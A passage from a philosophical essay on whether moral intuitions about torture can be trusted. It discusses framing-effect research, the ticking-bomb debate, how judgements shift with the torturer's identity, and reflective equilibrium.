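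This shows that it can be dangerous for officials to believe in a moral exception, even if one exists. McMahan considers whether morality might then require people to deceive themselves into believing in an absolute ban. He thinks this self-deception is unnecessary because he expects ordinary people to find his practical case against torture more convincing than an absolute rule.

Mayerfeld has a better argument about evidence. Because real ticking bomb cases are rare, and fear makes people see them where they don't exist, an officer who believes he is in one is very probably mistaken. He should therefore distrust his certainty and refuse to torture. McMahan agrees about most real situations. If an officer held back and later learned that torture might have prevented an attack, McMahan would tell him that he had acted as he should have on the evidence he had.

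They still disagree about the officer who really does know. Mayerfeld imagines someone who watches a terrorist lock a bomb around a child's neck, when only the terrorist has the combination. He allows that a moral exception might be possible for a case this specific, but doesn't think anyone could word it to cover cases that actually happen.

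## How far these findings undermine moral intuition

McMahan and Mayerfeld both ask readers to trust their reaction to an invented case. If people react differently when only the torturer changes, a sceptic can argue that neither philosopher should rely on such reactions:

1. People's judgements of torture vary with who the torturer is.
2. Who the torturer is makes no moral difference.
3. Judgements that vary with something that makes no moral difference are poor evidence about right and wrong.
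4. So people's judgements of torture are poor evidence about whether it is right or wrong.

The experiments on national identity support Step 1 fairly well. People judged their own country's torturers more leniently, though they did not necessarily approve of the torture.

### Sinnott-Armstrong's argument from framing effects

Step 3 resembles a more general argument by the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong against moral intuitionism, the view that some moral beliefs are justified without support from any other belief. *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2014) sets out his argument that framing effects make moral intuitions unreliable in many circumstances, and that we ought to know this. On this argument, intuitions formed in those circumstances need support from other beliefs to be justified, though they may still be true.

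In the best-known demonstration of a framing effect, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. The share choosing the safer programme was 72% when it was described as one that would "save" 200 people, but 22% when it was described as one under which 400 would "die".

Demaree-Cotton leaves this example out of her own survey of the evidence because the question asks what people would choose, not what is morally right. Her main reply to Sinnott-Armstrong is that framing undermines moral intuitions only if it decides people's answers often enough to make them unreliable. In one experiment she discusses, participants read about a man who lies to a buyer about a defect in the car he is selling. The buyer is a stranger in one version and a friend in the other. Of the participants who read about the stranger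 first, 88% rated lying to the friend as worse, compared with 66% of those who read about the friend first. She infers that the order decided the answer for 22% of people and made no difference to the other 78%.

Across the studies Demaree-Cotton collected, the share of answers unaffected by the frame averaged about 80%. Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested that a belief is unjustified if the believer should think the chance of error is as high as 45%. Demaree-Cotton thinks a 20% chance that the frame decided the answer is well below that.

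Sinnott-Armstrong and several colleagues have since disputed her method. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, object that subtracting one group's result from another's does not show how many individuals would change their answers. In the car experiment, 88% of one group said yes and 66% of the other did. This could mean that 22% of people would switch from yes to no and nobody would switch the other way. But the totals would be the same if 34% switched from yes to no and 12% from no to yes, and then 46% would have changed their answers. Researchers have to show the same people both versions to find out how many change. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, did this for four types of framing effect and concluded that the results strengthen the case against some moral judgements.

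Demaree-Cotton also treats a stable judgement as a reliable one. Suppose 80 people in 100 would give the same yes-or-no answer under both wordings and 20 would switch. If chance decides which wording each person sees, about ten of the 20 will be wrong. If the other 80 all agree, they could all be right or all wrong. If they split 40 to 40, 40 of them are wrong, and the wording is the smaller source of error. Americans were split almost evenly on torture in Pew's 2016 poll, so if all the respondents understood the question in the same way, about half were wrong, whatever effect the wording had.

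McDonald and colleagues combined 109 articles with 49,564 participants, all comparing positive wording such as "lives saved" with negative wording such as "lives lost". The average effect in experiments that gave each wording to a different group was a *d* of 0.50. Many results were barely statistically significant, which suggests that weaker results went unpublished. After correcting for this, the researchers estimated a *d* of 0.22. If opinion is about evenly divided, 0.50 corresponds to a difference of roughly 20 percentage points and 0.22 to roughly nine.

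McDonald and colleagues say their evidence makes moral intuitions look less reliable than Demaree-Cotton suggests, but their corrected estimate is smaller than the typical effect in her table. The comparison is loose, because most of the studies in her table varied the order of the stories and theirs varied the wording. Still, it hardly supports a more pessimistic view than hers.

Other researchers have moved towards her position. In *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable*, Joshua Knobe, a founder of experimental philosophy, says he had expected intuitions to vary considerably across groups and situations and was "completely caught off guard" when they did not. Framing is a partial exception to this stability. According to the Experimental Philosophy Blog, framing effects still look solid, whereas research on priming, in which barely noticeable cues were supposed to change people's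 judgements, has repeatedly failed to replicate.

The way a case is framed may change how firmly a reader holds a verdict without changing the verdict. In *Reliable but not home free?*, Andow argues that this is a problem for moral philosophy in itself. Tarrant and colleagues may have found this effect, since they asked readers how justified the torture was rather than whether it was justified.

As McDonald and colleagues say, the amount of unreliability that is acceptable also depends on how serious a mistake would be. An intuition reliable enough to settle an argument over dinner may not be reliable enough for deciding whether to hurt a captive. So step 3 is sound if the variation is too large for the decision being made, and for torture it does not have to be very large.

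### Judging yourself and judging someone else

Step 2 is much less secure. The closest experiments outside research on torture change the agent from "you" to somebody else. Nadelhoffer and Feltz (2008), in *The Actor–Observer Bias and Moral Intuitions*, asked students about a runaway trolley that will kill five workers unless someone diverts it towards one. 65% said diverting it was permissible when "you" stood at the switch, compared with 90% when "John" did.

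Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, put the same case to 49 professional philosophers and got the opposite pattern. They also used a story by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a captain is about to have 20 villagers shot but offers a visitor the chance to save 19 by killing one himself. They asked participants whether the visitor was morally obliged to accept.

| Share answering yes | "You" | Another person |
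|---|---|---|
| Students: may divert the trolley | 65% | 90% |
| Philosophers: may divert the trolley | 89% | 64% |
| Students: must kill one villager | 19% | 53% |
| Philosophers: must kill one villager | 36% | 9% |

On these figures, students are stricter about what others must do, and philosophers are stricter about what they themselves must do. Tobia and colleagues used the figures to argue against the idea that philosophers' expertise makes their intuitions more trustworthy. But only about 20 students read each version of the villagers story, so the 34-point gap comes from about six people.

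In 2018, a team repeated Nadelhoffer and Feltz's study and did not find the same effect. Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, included a similar comparison in a large online study of moral philosophers and laypeople, and concluded that the effect is "probably a non-effect in both groups". The earlier figures are therefore not good evidence that people generally have one moral standard for themselves and another for everyone else.

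People may still judge themselves differently from others for other kinds of act. Hirschfeld-Kroen, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *When my wrongs are worse than yours*, found that people judge accidental harm differently when they have caused it themselves. Someone who runs over a neighbour's dog knows whether she was looking at the road, while an onlooker has to guess.

Philosophers' training doesn't protect them from all framing effects. Horvath and Wiegmann found that the framing of a version of the disease problem influenced moral philosophers too, though only laypeople were clearly influenced by whether a question mentioned five swimmers being saved or a fisherman being killed. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found that even high levels of academic expertise did not appear to reduce framing or order effects in the types of case they tested. So philosophers can't defend an intuition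 about torture by citing their training.

### When the torturer's identity is relevant

Even if the difference between "you" and "John" had been real, Demaree-Cotton doubts that it would have been a framing effect. A reader who imagines herself at the switch knows a lot about her own motives and abilities and how she would feel afterwards, but none of this about John. She could reasonably judge the two cases differently because she has different information about them.

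Tobia and colleagues anticipated this reply. They think it implausible that an act could be permissible for one person and not for another if everything else is equal, but they allow that a person's identity might be a sign of something that does matter. Anyone who argues this has to show that people really hold the relevant belief, for example that their own motives are better than John's, and that the belief is usually true.

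If a reader excuses torture by her own country's security service but condemns it by a foreign one, her intuition is sound only if she believes the services differ in some way that matters and she is right. If she is wrong but has good grounds for her belief, we shouldn't accuse her of bias, but her intuition is still misleading evidence about the torture.

The most likely differences between torturers are in competence, aims and restraint. It is reasonable to hold a record of arresting the wrong people against a service, because that record is evidence about its competence. Restraint is harder to judge from outside, but a service has a stronger reason to stop when it should if inspectors can enter its prisons without warning. Aims can also be part of what makes an act right or wrong. On McMahan's theory, rescuers might be permitted to do things to the jailer that robbers would not be, however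 skilled and restrained the robbers were.

The torturer's identity becomes less useful as evidence about the captive when better evidence is available. Suppose a reader thinks that her own service has the right man with probability 0.9 and a foreign service with probability 0.6. An independent inspector then examines both cases and reports that each captive is the right man. If inspectors say this about 95% of right captives and 5% of wrong ones, the probabilities rise to 0.99 and 0.97, and the gap between the services shrinks from 30 percentage points to about three. If the reader trusts both inspections equally and still judges the two services very differently, doubts about whether the captives are the right men cannot explain the difference.

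The torturer's identity can also matter morally without being evidence of something else. A judge may send a thief to prison, but a neighbour may not lock the same thief in a cellar. Similarly, someone might hold that if torture were ever permissible, only a public official could carry it out. That view would distinguish an officer from a gangster, but not a British officer from a Russian one with the same powers. Citizens also have some responsibility for what their government does in their name and with their taxes. This gives them good reason to protest more about torture by their own country, but not to find it easier to justify.

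Step 2 is therefore false as it stands, but a narrower claim is hard to deny. If two officers have the same authority, aims, evidence, methods and supervision, whether the torture is permissible does not depend on which of them is the reader's compatriot. With this claim in place of step 2, the argument discredits only the part of a judgement that still depends on nationality when those facts are the same, so it does not count against a person who judges both officers alike.

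Knowing the direction of a bias can even make some judgements more credible. If loyalty tends to make people lenient towards their own side, then a British reader who condemns torture by British officers has probably not done so out of loyalty. Her judgement is better evidence than the same condemnation of a Russian officer, in roughly the way that a confession is better evidence than an accusation. (The comparison fails for a confession under torture, and for a reader who dislikes her own government.)

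### Three ways to treat intuitions

Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher, and Peter Singer, a utilitarian philosopher, would give many of our intuitions about harm little weight because of where they come from, and would pay more attention to consequences. *One Waterboarding Is a Tragedy; A Million Is a Statistic* (Sanchez 2009) describes research by Greene and the psychologist Jonathan Haidt suggesting that evolution made people especially sensitive to harm that is intentional and close at hand. That would explain why many people would divert a trolley towards one man to save several others but would not push a man in front of it. Singer argues that the way our ancestors were able to kill has no bearing on which ways of killing are worse.

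As Sanchez points out, explaining how an intuition arose doesn't settle whether it is sound. The concern for other people's suffering that makes consequences matter to us presumably has an evolutionary history too. A more practical objection is that someone who ignores her horror at torture and counts lives must still estimate whether the interrogators have the right man and whether he will talk. Trust and loyalty affect those estimates, so her calculation could have the same bias as her intuition.

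McMahan and the philosopher Frances Kamm keep the intuitions and refine the cases. McMahan imagines a man who wants to prove his endurance, so he pays a regime's torturers to use a pain machine on him for an hour and tells them not to stop if he begs. McMahan finds it absurd to call this a grave wrong. The torturers, the machine and the pain are the same as in their normal work, so the case isolates the effect of consent. An absolutist can answer that pain a man has paid for is not torture, as the Stanford Encyclopedia's definition implies, but she is then stating more exactly what she opposes.

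Careful people can refine their cases and still disagree. McMahan compares an agent who intends a harm with one who merely foresees it. If a large majority of people from various cultures judged the two differently, he would take that as some evidence that intention affects permissibility. Kamm, who is famous for the precision of her cases, argues that it generally does not. It is unclear how another pair of cases would settle this. Removing every distracting detail also takes a case further from anything readers have experience of judging, and they may put some of the details back, as many people did when they were told that something "will" happen and doubted that it would.

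The third approach is reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls made famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). You begin with judgements you have made calmly and without a personal stake, and look for principles that would explain them. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, you revise whichever you have less reason to accept, and continue until they fit together. In the fuller version, they must also fit what you know about the world and the best arguments for rival theories. A reader who excuses her own service and condemns another for the same act would have to find a relevant difference between the two cases or give up one of the verdicts.

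The best objection to reflective equilibrium is that a person can reach it from bad starting points. Someone who glorifies her nation might resolve the conflict by adopting the principle that nations may do whatever protects them. The order in which she considers the cases may also affect which principle she accepts, as it seems to have done for some philosophers in an earlier study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, which Demaree-Cotton includes in her table. The philosophers judged several dilemmas and then said whether they accepted the principle that killing one person as a means of saving several is worse than killing one as a side effect. Among those who saw the side-effect dilemmas first, 62% accepted the principle, compared with 46% of those who saw the others first.

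Reflective equilibrium is still the most promising of the three approaches because it can incorporate the best points of the other two. A reader's judgements must fit the evidence of bias, among other facts, and refined cases help her find out what she is responding to. But she needs to compare her conclusions with those of people who started from different views, including people who would expect to be the ones interrogated.

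### Checking a judgement in favour of torture

Suppose a British reader learns that British officers kept a captured man awake for three days to find out where he had hidden a bomb on a cruise ship. The passengers come from many countries, and the man is neither British nor Russian. The reader rates the interrogation 7 on a scale from 0 (completely unjustified) to 10 (completely justified).

She begins the check by writing down her assumptions that the man had hidden the bomb, that he would probably talk in time, and that a senior officer would step in if anything went wrong. The story stated the first as fact, but she sees that she believed it partly because the officers were British.

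She then judges the same story with Russian officers and gives it a 2. Because she keeps the captive the same, this test is narrower than a full role reversal.

Finally she settles the facts, one at a time and in the same words for both versions. A camera recorded the man planting the bomb. Three days without sleep have an even chance of making him talk before it explodes. A foreign judge watches throughout and can end the interrogation. Her ratings, which are invented, might go like this:

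| What the story settles | British officers | Russian officers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the basic facts | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| His guilt | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| His guilt and the odds of success | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| His guilt, the odds and the oversight | 6 | 5 | 1 |

Her rating of the British officers falls when she learns the odds, because she had expected them to do better. By the end, four of the five points in the gap have gone, and these apparently came from her beliefs about guilt, success and supervision. The check does not show that those beliefs were reasonable, since she may have got them from well-sourced newspapers or from spy films.

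The remaining one-point difference could come from loyalty. It could also come from something the story leaves open, such as what the Russians will do with the man afterwards, or from doubt that the judge could stop them. She can test this by asking herself what she expects to happen in each version. If she expects the same in both and still favours the British officers by a point, at least one of her ratings is mistaken.

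If a reader rates two versions of a case differently, comparing the ratings doesn't show which one is right. Perhaps both should be 5, or both should be 6, or both should be 0 because torture is always wrong. A reader who gives every version a 9 has no gap between ratings but may be making the same mistake each time.

She should also be careful about order, because after rating the British officers she may adjust her second answer to look consistent with the first, even to herself. She could start with the Russians on another day, and a researcher could avoid the problem by giving each version to different people.

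### Checking opposition to torture

Opponents of torture make background assumptions too. Suppose another reader condemns CIA officers for keeping a man awake to find out where he is holding hostages. She may have pictured a bewildered, innocent man and interrogators who enjoy their work. She then swaps the agents and imagines members of a resistance movement she admires doing the same thing to the same man for the same reason. If she finds this easier to accept, some of her opposition came from her opinion of the CIA. That opinion may be a sensible response to the agency's record, or hostility that no evidence would change.

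So she assumes the same facts as before: the man is certainly the kidnapper, he has an even chance of talking in time, and a judge can intervene. If she still condemns the CIA and excuses the resistance, she has the same problem as the British reader, though her loyalties are the opposite.

If instead she stops objecting to either group, her opposition rested on the risk of error and abuse. She can still oppose real interrogations, where nobody can guarantee such facts. But she should defend that view with evidence about real services, not with her horror at the original story.

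She may well condemn both groups as firmly as ever. If so, the agent's identity does not explain her opposition, and the sceptic's argument about agents gives her no reason to abandon it. Another irrelevant factor, such as the physical closeness of torture, might still be influencing her. She can test for this by imagining that the interrogators use a machine controlled from another city. If the torture then seems better, closeness has affected her judgement, and Sanchez thinks a moral distinction based on closeness alone would be hard to defend.

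Sanchez has more sympathy for a distinction based on intention. Civilian suffering may be an unavoidable side effect of bombing a military target, but interrogators who torture need the captive to suffer, and they increase the pain until he breaks. A commenter on his post objected that interrogators want information and use suffering only as a means to it. Sanchez accepted that the suffering is a means but held that aiming at it still makes a moral difference, though he was not sure the distinction could ultimately be defended.

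An opponent whose verdict stays the same through all these changes may be responding to that distinction, or to the wrong of breaking someone's will. She cannot learn from the check whether either is a good enough reason to let the hostages die. Sanchez also suggests that horror at torture is useful in wartime as a limit people refuse to cross, even if they are not certain that it matches the line between right and wrong. That gives an interrogator a reason to keep the reaction, because the man in front of him may not be the kidnapper. But it does not make the reaction better evidence that torturing the actual kidnapper would be wrong.
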